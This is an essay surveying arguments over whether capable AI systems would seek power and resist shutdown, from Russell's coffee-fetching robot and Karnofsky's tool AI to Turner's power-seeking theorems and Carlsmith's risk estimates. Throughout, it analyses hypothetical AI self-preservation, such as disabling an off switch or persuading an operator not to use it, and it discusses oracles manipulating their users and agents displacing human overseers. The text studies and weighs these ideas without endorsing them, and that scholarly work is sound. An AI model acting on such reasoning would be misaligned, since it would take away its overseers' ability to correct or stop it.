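In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument about the off switch, but that people in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun objected that a desire for survival or power comes from evolution, not intelligence.

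Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributed human despots to natural selection acting on one species of primate, and accused AI pessimists of projecting alpha-male psychology onto machines. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019). They argued that animals evolved a survival instinct because it helped them leave descendants, whereas AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They compared intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They added that orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and that the females do not seek dominance.

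This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that more intelligent beings naturally want to rule less intelligent ones, but Bostrom didn't think that. He expected some machines to place no value on survival for its own sake, but argued that they would still have a reason to survive in order to achieve something else. Pinker accepts the orthogonality thesis, so the disagreement is about what a machine will do once it has a goal. In the Future of Life Institute's recorded debate *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), he calls the thesis a fancy name for the philosopher David Hume's distinction between our goals and our intelligence.

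Russell replied to both critics that leaving out a survival instinct makes no difference, because self-preservation will appear anyway as a subgoal of whatever objective people build in. He had already illustrated this in *Scientific American* in 2016 with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch.

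### The 2019 exchange

LeCun shared his article on Facebook in September 2019, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces his discussion with Russell, Zador and Bengio in the comments. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance of shutdown, because this version of the off-switch calculation has no penalty for preventing shutdown.

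LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He is largely right if the goal is limited and disabling the off switch has a realistic downside. A robot that is 99 per cent sure it has delivered the coffee has at most 1 unit left to gain from staying on, so it wouldn't give up 5 units to disable the switch. But goals such as maximising a company's profits have no natural end.

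His main reply was that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which would be like building a car without brakes. The 50-unit penalty is such a safeguard, but it deters only the action it penalises. If the system would lose only 10 units by talking its operator out of using the switch, it would still expect 90. Russell thought designers could never list everything that matters. In the 2020 debate, he said nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, though many people would be upset if a machine changed it.

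LeCun also argued that people could correct an objective when problems appeared. Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because a capable company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both points are fair, but Facebook's software could not resist the correction. Bostrom's second instrumental goal, keeping the same final goal, is a reason to expect a more capable agent would resist.

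Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan outside Russell's model, because people might retaliate. The calculation partly supports him. If tampering with the switch carries a risk above 25 per cent that people will notice and shut the system down at once, the system does better to leave the switch alone. The risk of being caught protects people only while they can detect tampering and respond to it, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent both. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch and leave people unharmed. Russell answered that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

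LeCun added that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, since developers trained systems in advance, which then carried out fixed tasks. That was a reasonable description before companies turned language models into agents.

Bengio concluded that the dispute was about whether people can prevent misalignment. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* later criticised both sides for confusion. The exchange did not settle how likely a capable system is to seek power at all, a question researchers later tried to answer with theorems.

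In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker called the paperclip scenario self-refuting because it requires a machine brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what people meant. Russell's answer to Brooks applies here too, since a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue something else. In the 2020 debate, Pinker pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. But the iPhone doesn't plan towards a goal, and the bee's behaviour fits Bostrom's view that survival matters only when it serves the goal.

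Russell and Pinker disagreed less about the probability of disaster than their arguments suggest. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings that would lead people to fix the problem or restrict further development. Pinker agreed that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be a menace, but he thought nobody would be foolish enough to empower one. He contrasted such a system with "tools that solve specific problems".

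## 2012 to 2019: whether a superintelligence could be only a tool

Holden Karnofsky preferred tools to a super-optimizer before Pinker did. In 2012, his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* proposed that even a machine far more intelligent than people could be a tool AI, which computes and displays options but leaves every action to people. Such a machine would have no goal of its own and take no action, so Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments would not apply to it. Critics doubted that a tool would be as harmless as it sounded, and some also doubted that people would settle for one when an agent could do more.

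### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a charity that was trying to work out how to give a superintelligent machine safe goals. He declined to recommend the institute, partly because he thought it had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.

His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get anyone to take the route.

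He described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of the best action and the alternatives that also score well. In almost all modern software, calculating and acting are separate steps, so he thought programmers could leave out the instruction to act.

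Earlier writers had usually imagined an oracle as an agent, either locked in a box or given the goal of answering helpfully. A tool in Karnofsky's sense has no motives that people would need to confine or correct. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not deliberately deceive anyone. He thought this should be the default picture of AGI, and complained that Omohundro had written goals into his definition of AI.

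Some people had told him that an AI would need to improve itself, which would make it an agent. He answered that self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. If a tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. Over time, people could drop the reviews that had proved unnecessary. Someone might still build an agent to win a race for power. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

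He also thought agents were far more dangerous than the institute did. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked an all-powerful agent's goals. A tool would let people test such goals before giving them to an agent. Bengio and colleagues later made a similar proposal, called Scientist AI.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He accepted that a machine that only plans might be the best design, but denied that it would be simple or obviously safe.

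Google Maps does not score every possible route, and a machine that made plans for the whole world could evaluate only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. Its advice would therefore depend on how it searched as well as on what it was maximising. The search might also require invention. Researchers needed about 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that improved on that would have to do original research and write its own programs.

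Displaying the result in a form people can understand is also hard. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Users would soon want explanations they could follow, so programmers might make the tool choose explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, in which case part of the software would be selecting actions by their effect on a person.

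Yudkowsky borrowed an example of how this could go wrong from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that he will die soon whatever he does. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The two men continued the argument in the comments, using AIXI as a test case. Karnofsky suggested a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky replied that there would be nothing readable to print, because AIXI combines a vast range of models whose only common feature is that they predict its next input.

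Asking the tool about a plan's effects would not help much either, unless it already knew which effects people care about. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The plans would look equally good if the tool's description left out the music, but a description of every effect would be too long for anyone to finish reading.

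Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet its map lets people judge its routes. That works for routes because a driver who follows a bad one soon finds out, but it is less reassuring for a plan that nobody can test before carrying it out. Most of Yudkowsky's objections, though, show that people might approve a bad plan, which is a different danger from a machine that takes resources for its own ends. The tool would have something like a goal only if it chose its words for their effect on the reader.

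Eric Drexler, whose proposal to confine superhuman machines Vinge had criticised in 1993, later suggested how to avoid this. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) distinguished between giving good advice and getting people to accept it. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 to a user who carried it out, but she is 30 per cent likely to accept it. Plan B would be worth 60, and she is 90 per cent likely to accept it. A system that ranks plans by what will happen after she reads its advice puts B first, by 54 to 30, and any wording that made her more likely to agree would raise a plan's score. A system that ranks them by what would happen if she carried them out puts A first, and persuading her would not raise a plan's score. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems whose advice is more appealing than it should be.

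### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom's 2014 book compared four types of superintelligence. A city with bad traffic could use each of them differently:

| Type | What it does | What it might do about the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Say where a new road would help most |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Build the road, then stop |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands | Run the city's transport indefinitely |
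| Tool | Runs like ordinary software, with no goal built in | Display the predicted effects of several roads |

Oracles are easier to confine than genies or sovereigns, and people can check some of their answers easily. Gwern Branwen writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that Bostrom's concerns about oracles include that one might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, that it might change the world to make its predictions easier, and that it would give immense power to whoever controlled it. The last danger doesn't require the machine to have a goal.

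Bostrom doubted that a tool would stay harmless if it contained a powerful search for plans, because a search returns whatever best meets its criterion, including solutions its users never thought to rule out. In one experiment he described, researchers had a program search for a way to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that seemed indispensable. The program found a circuit that acted as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. People might miss an equally odd step in a plan for a whole economy, which is harder to examine than a circuit.

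The search could also become dangerous before it produced an answer. A capable program would plan how to search, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. Bostrom thought the best plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt. The program would take these steps before it made any recommendation that a person could reject.

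This can happen only if the program can act while it searches. Karnofsky's tool works from fixed data and has no instruction to act, so it couldn't acquire more computers unless its designers had left it some other way to reach them. But if a tool has to write and run its own programs, as Yudkowsky expected, calculating becomes harder to separate from acting.

A tool might also recommend that people turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 post on the forum *LessWrong*, points out that the best plan will use the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and that the tool may be the most effective of them. The owner could refuse, but would then be rejecting the plan the tool ranked highest.

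### Why agents might outcompete tools

Karnofsky had argued that practically all software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that most of it doesn't. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control and factory robots move their arms without waiting for human approval. We mostly notice the programs that do wait for it.

Gwern argued that competition would push AI in the same direction because people want results more than advice. A passenger wants to arrive without driving, and an investor wants profits rather than tips about which share to hold for a few microseconds. Even Google Maps affects the world through the people who follow it. If enough drivers take the route that looks best for each of them, traffic can get worse for everyone.

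Requiring a person to approve every action also limits how fast a system can work. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which implies that speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, an infinitely fast algorithm would only double the system's speed.

Suppose a task has 500 steps and a person spends two minutes approving each one. The approvals take 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. If the machine needs six seconds per step, its own work takes 50 minutes. Removing the approvals would therefore save nearly 17 hours, while making the machine ten times as fast would save 45 minutes.

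People may also become worse at catching mistakes as the machine improves. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, they increasingly lost through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

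A company could have a person approve only the ten most important of the 500 steps, which would take 20 minutes. This protects people only if someone can tell in advance which steps are important. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. This economic argument doesn't settle whether a superintelligent tool would be safe, but it gives a reason to expect that people would replace it with an agent.

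### Whether agents would also learn better

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns more if it can choose its next action. Gwern counted choosing which photograph to study, or how long to work on a hard question, as actions. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from another cat than from another dog, so it helps if the program can choose the next photograph.

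Choosing its own examples can greatly reduce the number of labels a program needs. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is labelled "low" or "high", depending on which side of an unknown threshold it falls. Finding the threshold to within a thousandth takes about 1,000 labels if the examples are random. It takes only about 10 if the program can choose them, starting with 0.5 and then repeatedly picking the middle of whichever half contains the threshold.

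Some skills are almost impossible to learn without trying things. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the record could not learn to pick anything up. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also concerns only performance, so an agent that matched a tool's answers might still be more dangerous.

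The learning argument gives less reason for concern than the word "agent" suggests. AlphaGo needed only a simulated board, and a system can choose which photographs to learn from without access to a bank account. The argument matters more if the most useful data come from real-world experiments, because a system must be able to act in the world to run them. Otherwise, developers could let a system act in simulations during training and then sell it as a tool that only gives advice, although it might keep a goal it acquired in training.

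### Drexler's services

Drexler argued that AI could reach a superintelligent level at every task without anyone building a superintelligent agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, might draw on more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person has, but only to translate text. Abilities that don't help with translation use computing power, so he expected developers who optimised the service for efficiency to remove them.

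The services would be comprehensive because some of them would develop new ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), an EA Global talk, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He added that agents would be useful products of this technology but not central to it.

This suggests a different route to Good's intelligence explosion. AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing tests and designing chips. As services took over these jobs, progress could become extremely fast without any machine redesigning itself. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence allows a collective form, so a full set of services might meet it even if no single service did.

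Drexler also used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence has limited scope. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a superintelligent system's only goal could be to finish one translation. Such a system would have no use for extra resources or for continuing to run afterwards.

He accepted that machines would take over decisions that depend on speed, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But he expected people to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options to a person. That person can choose a strategy in advance and still allow a fast response. For example, the United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and the strategy includes immediate retaliation.

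This partly solves the problem of approval times, because a person could approve one plan instead of 500 steps. But the system carrying out the plan then has a lot of autonomy, and the person's control depends on how well the plan anticipates what will happen.

Drexler did not think services would be safe by default. They could help people do harm or build dangerous agents, and he thought someone would probably build a general agent unless others prevented it. He hoped by then people would have superintelligent advice and security services to help contain it.

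### The replies to Drexler

The researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler several times before publishing his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weaker ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks don't divide neatly into parts. Ngo, for example, had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote his reply, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Engineers were already finding that systems trained as a whole outperformed systems assembled from parts with fixed roles. Many jobs also need the same abilities, so it would often be more efficient to build those abilities into one system.

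Ngo conceded that such a system might still contain modules. But Drexler's proposal depends on people knowing what task each service performs. Without that condition, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent.

A set of services might also behave as an agent. An overseer has to combine them for each new task, and Ngo thought it would need broad knowledge of the world and enough time to follow long projects. If the overseer had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about whether it could compete with a unified one.

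Companies might create a similar agent by removing people. Ngo imagined a company where one AI gives strategic advice, another carries it out, and the chief executive can't improve on either's work. The company no longer needs the executive, so it might merge the two systems and tell the result to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

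Drexler's general reply to the claim that many services amount to one agent was that a customer can ask one service to criticise another's plan, and that services with different tasks have no single quantity they all maximise. This shows that a set of services needn't act as one agent, but not that it never will. Drexler acknowledged that interactions between services could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and called for more research on how to avoid this.

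### What each side expected people to build

These writers also made different predictions about future products and how much control people would keep:

| | Products | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Tools by default, though someone might build an agent to gain power | People choose among the options a tool displays |
| Yudkowsky | No general tendency towards tools, since most software already acts without asking | People stay involved where their advice is worth its cost |
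| Gwern | Agents, unless they are considerably worse than tools | People gradually drop out because they slow the system down |
| Drexler | Bounded services first, including some limited agents | People keep strategic decisions and hand over urgent ones |
| Ngo | Services that can do most skilled jobs, then more capable unified agents | Competition pushes people out, including from senior roles |

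Companies later turned chatbots into agents, as Gwern's argument implied they would. But Drexler also expected people to build agents for limited tasks, so this doesn't settle their disagreement. A better test is whether people give agents open-ended aims, such as running a company for profit, or continue to set the strategy themselves.

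## 2018 to 2024: whether capable systems must pursue goals and seek power

Gwern and Drexler disagreed about whether people would choose to build agents. That choice would matter much less if any sufficiently capable system pursued goals anyway. Some AI safety researchers thought such systems would, because a system without consistent preferences wastes resources. From 2018, critics argued that this reasoning depends on assumptions its supporters had rarely stated. Other researchers meanwhile tried to prove that seeking power is useful for most goals, or to estimate how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

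### The coherence argument

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 euro to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C, then B, then A again. It pays each time, so after three swaps it has A again and is 3 euros poorer, and the trader can start again. Economists call this a money pump. Omohundro's driver has the same kind of circular preferences and burns petrol circling three cities.

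The agent could escape by ranking the items consistently. According to coherence arguments, which generalise from this case, an agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. A highly capable agent would presumably avoid such strategies, so it would maximise expected utility. Many readers concluded that it would pursue goals in the way Omohundro and Bostrom had described.

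The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), rejected that last step because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history, yet it isn't pursuing a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise argues that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Even the victim of the money pump might value making those three swaps more than anything else, in which case they were worth the 3 euros.

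Coherence therefore rules out no behaviour until we specify what the agent's preferences are about. If they cover only the items and money it ends up with, it is a mistake to pay for a series of trades that returns the agent to the item it started with, but no behaviour counts as a mistake if they can cover entire histories.

In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez accepted that Shah's argument was technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) described this connection as a pressure. A system that already cares about some outcomes does worse by its own standards when its choices conflict, so it has a reason to remove the conflict. This pressure could make a partly goal-directed system more goal-directed over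 time. It is harder to see how it could affect a system that cares about no outcomes.

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) argued that coherence places some constraints on a system in simple settings. His first example was a program that stores the results of earlier calculations. If each number in a sequence is the sum of the two before it, the stored numbers must follow the same rule, and a program can fail this test. An agent's estimates of how good different positions are can fail a similar test. But the test works because the setting already fixes what counts as a good result.

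Training could make the missing assumption true. If developers reward a system for results, such as working software or money earned, a policy that spends resources only to end up where it started scores badly, and training tends to remove it. This is a good reason to expect some systems to be goal-directed, but it depends on what developers reward, so it doesn't show that every capable system must be.

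### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step of the argument. He claimed that no theorem shows that agents will follow dominated strategies if they can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

The best-known candidate is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As Thornley sets it out, it has four axioms:

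- Completeness: the agent prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: its preference between two gambles doesn't change if someone mixes the same third gamble into both.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it maximises expected utility. But the theorem assumes the axioms and doesn't show that breaking one leaves an agent worse off. The money pump is an argument for transitivity only.

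Completeness is the easiest to doubt. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo. If it were indifferent between them, adding 10 euros to the Rome trip would make it prefer Rome, but it may still have no preference. It might then swap the Rome trip and the 10 euros for the Oslo trip, and later swap Oslo for the Rome trip alone, losing 10 euros. It can avoid this loss without having a complete ranking, by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

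One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and replied that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of constructing money pumps. The dispute is partly about words, since we could reasonably call von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a coherence theorem. But anyone who claims that agents with incomplete preferences must lose money needs to show how, and the rule about rejected options makes that difficult.

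The dispute bears on whether a highly capable agent would disable its off switch. An agent with no preference between working for longer and stopping sooner would have no reason to give up 5 units to disable the switch. If a highly capable agent can have incomplete preferences without wasting resources, its designers might be able to remove the incentive to disable the switch without making the agent less capable.

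### The power-seeking theorem

LeCun and Russell had argued about instrumental convergence using examples such as a robot that fetches coffee. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the question mathematically. They assumed that a capable system has a goal, without asking whether it must, and asked what most goals would lead it to do.

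Turner and colleagues studied an agent that moves among a finite set of states, each of which gives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward. They asked which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states.

Suppose the agent can go to any of four end states, one of which is shutdown, and must then stay there. The four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, so it will go to the end state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to be that one, so avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 3/4. If there were 99 end states besides shutdown, the probability would be 99 per cent.

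The theorem also covers rewards that aren't random. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the other three end states are worth 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to distribute these numbers among the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and the other 18 favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues say that an action "tends to" be optimal when at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. They prove that this holds whenever the options that follow the action include a copy of the options that follow the alternative, given some conditions on how the two sets of options connect.

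They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and R(s) is the reward there, which the agent can no longer affect. V\* is the most reward it can collect from that state onwards. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for an agent that gives more weight to the future. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the shutdown state has a power of 50, the average of a single draw. For an agent with γ close to 1, a state from which it can choose among three end states has a power of 75, the average of the best of three draws.

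The result applies to much larger environments. In Pac-Man, hitting a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

How often avoiding shutdown is optimal depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. If the three other end states lie behind a door, an agent that maximizes only its next reward compares shutdown with the space just behind the door. Each is equally likely to give the higher reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal only half the time.

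More power isn't always better for the agent either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leaves three final positions open, and another leads more directly to two of them. The first action gives more power (3/4 against 2/3 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it is optimal for only one goal in three, because it is a slower route to the two positions that both actions can reach.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

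### From optimal policies to trained networks

Real systems rarely find the optimal policy for a large task. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the result also holds for systems without an optimal policy if they are retargetable, meaning that changing their goal can redirect them from one outcome to another. Suppose an imperfect agent picks the best of the four end states 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Averaged over the 24 rearrangements, it still avoids shutdown three-quarters of the time.

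In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the analysis to goals that a system learns. Many different goals can fit the same training rewards, especially if nobody tried to shut the system down during training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argued that an agent that learns one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

These extensions still assume that training gives the system a goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, sets a similar condition, predicting that learned policies will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function developers trained them on. According to *The Veto Variable*, Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. In training, a reward strengthens whatever processing came before it. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee might therefore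 develop a habit of going to the kitchen when someone asks for coffee, without learning to seek rewards.

If Turner is right, we can't infer what a network will do by counting reward functions. We would need to know which habits and goals its training produced. *The Veto Variable* describes the theorems as results about tendencies across possible goals, not about any particular agent. It leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

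### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doesn't dispute the mathematics but doubts that it supports a prediction of catastrophe. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. With ten dream states, three others and rewards that are again independent, entering Dreamland is optimal with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent.

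Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. But then counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument about shutdown depends on that counting.

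A defender could reply that most useful goals concern the outside world. A system with the goal of making paperclips would prefer a world with many paperclips to one with few, but would be indifferent between two ways of counting sheep. This is a good answer to the Dreamland example, but it adds an assumption about which goals systems will have. The theorem then no longer applies to goals in general, and that generality was much of its appeal.

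Thorstad also objects that the rearrangements give little information about any actual agent. If shutdown is worth 10 to an agent and nothing else is worth more than 7, the agent will shut itself down. The 18 rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown matter only if training could easily have produced one of them. He compares the agent to a person who helps an old lady across the street. The helper could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, so most rearrangements of the helper's values favour a crime. It doesn't follow that the helper came close to becoming a criminal.

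Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem can't be used to estimate how hard, because it doesn't model training.

Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, studied what superintelligent agents would do if we assumed little about their goals. Thorstad reports that Gallow, too, found that they may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer other agents to interact with. Preferring to have options also doesn't mean preferring to make them as secure as possible. He concludes that we would have to assume more about agents' nature and motives to show that they will seek power in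 a harmful way.

How reassuring Gallow's argument is depends on how useful people would be to a superintelligence. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent would cooperate with people only while doing so produced more digits. But Gallow does show that keeping one's options open is a different policy from taking control from everyone else. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent that puts itself in a better position to save whales is also seeking power.

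### Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to avoid relying on utility functions altogether. Carlsmith then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He examined the risk by 2070 from systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
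- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the model is good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require superintelligence, since a system could meet its criteria without outperforming people in nearly every domain. AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only a Go board. A system that writes a business plan on request isn't necessarily an agentic planner, because it may not be choosing its words to achieve an objective. But a system that can only answer questions would be an agentic planner if it chose its answers to promote an objective. The argument therefore requires a system to have goals, but the system doesn't need many ways to act, at least at the start.

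Carlsmith focused on power-seeking because other accidents are easier to contain. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to stop people cleaning it up. An AI system that doesn't seek power may still do a lot of harm, but its existing power limits how much, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. He found it much harder to see why people would fail to correct such a problem before it became existential.

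He gave three reasons to expect people to build strategically aware planners. Many valuable tasks, such as running a company or a series of experiments, seem to need planning. Training a general planner and then adapting it might be the most efficient way to automate many tasks. And planning might emerge in a sophisticated system even if nobody wanted it. He put the most weight on the first reason, the usefulness of planners, and said he would be substantially comforted if they turned out not to be uniquely useful.

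He also had doubts, because he thought people had often been wrong to assume that a machine would need the same abilities a person uses for a task. Self-driving cars, for example, work with little understanding of the wider world.

Like Ngo, he thought that separate services could together form an agent. One system might generate plans for a company, and another might predict their effect on earnings. A third could predict whether a panel of judges would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system would try to increase the company's earnings, even though none of its parts does so alone.

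### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The labels below are Thorstad's.

| Premise | Estimate | Running product | How it involves agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost by 2070 | 0.65 | 65% | The systems must plan as well as be capable |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 52% | Planning must be useful or hard to avoid |
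| Alignment Difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 0.40 | 20.8% | The systems' objectives must be hard to get right |
| Power-Seeking: some seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 13.5% | The systems must act on faulty objectives |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 5.4% | The systems must overcome human attempts to stop them |
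| Catastrophe: the result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% | None, since this concerns only how bad the result is |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives about 5 per cent. Five of the premises involve agency, but the Incentives premise isolates it best. Carlsmith gives that premise a 20 per cent chance of being false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful for the tasks people want done.

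Changing the estimates shows how much depends on each:

| Change | Product |
|---|---|
| Incentives falls from 0.80 to 0.40 | 2.6% |
| Incentives falls to 0.10 | 0.6% |
| Incentives rises to 1 | 6.4% |
| Possibility and Incentives both rise to 1 | 9.9% |
| Alignment Difficulty rises from 0.40 to 0.80 | 10.3% |
| Power-Seeking falls from 0.65 to 0.10 | 0.8% |

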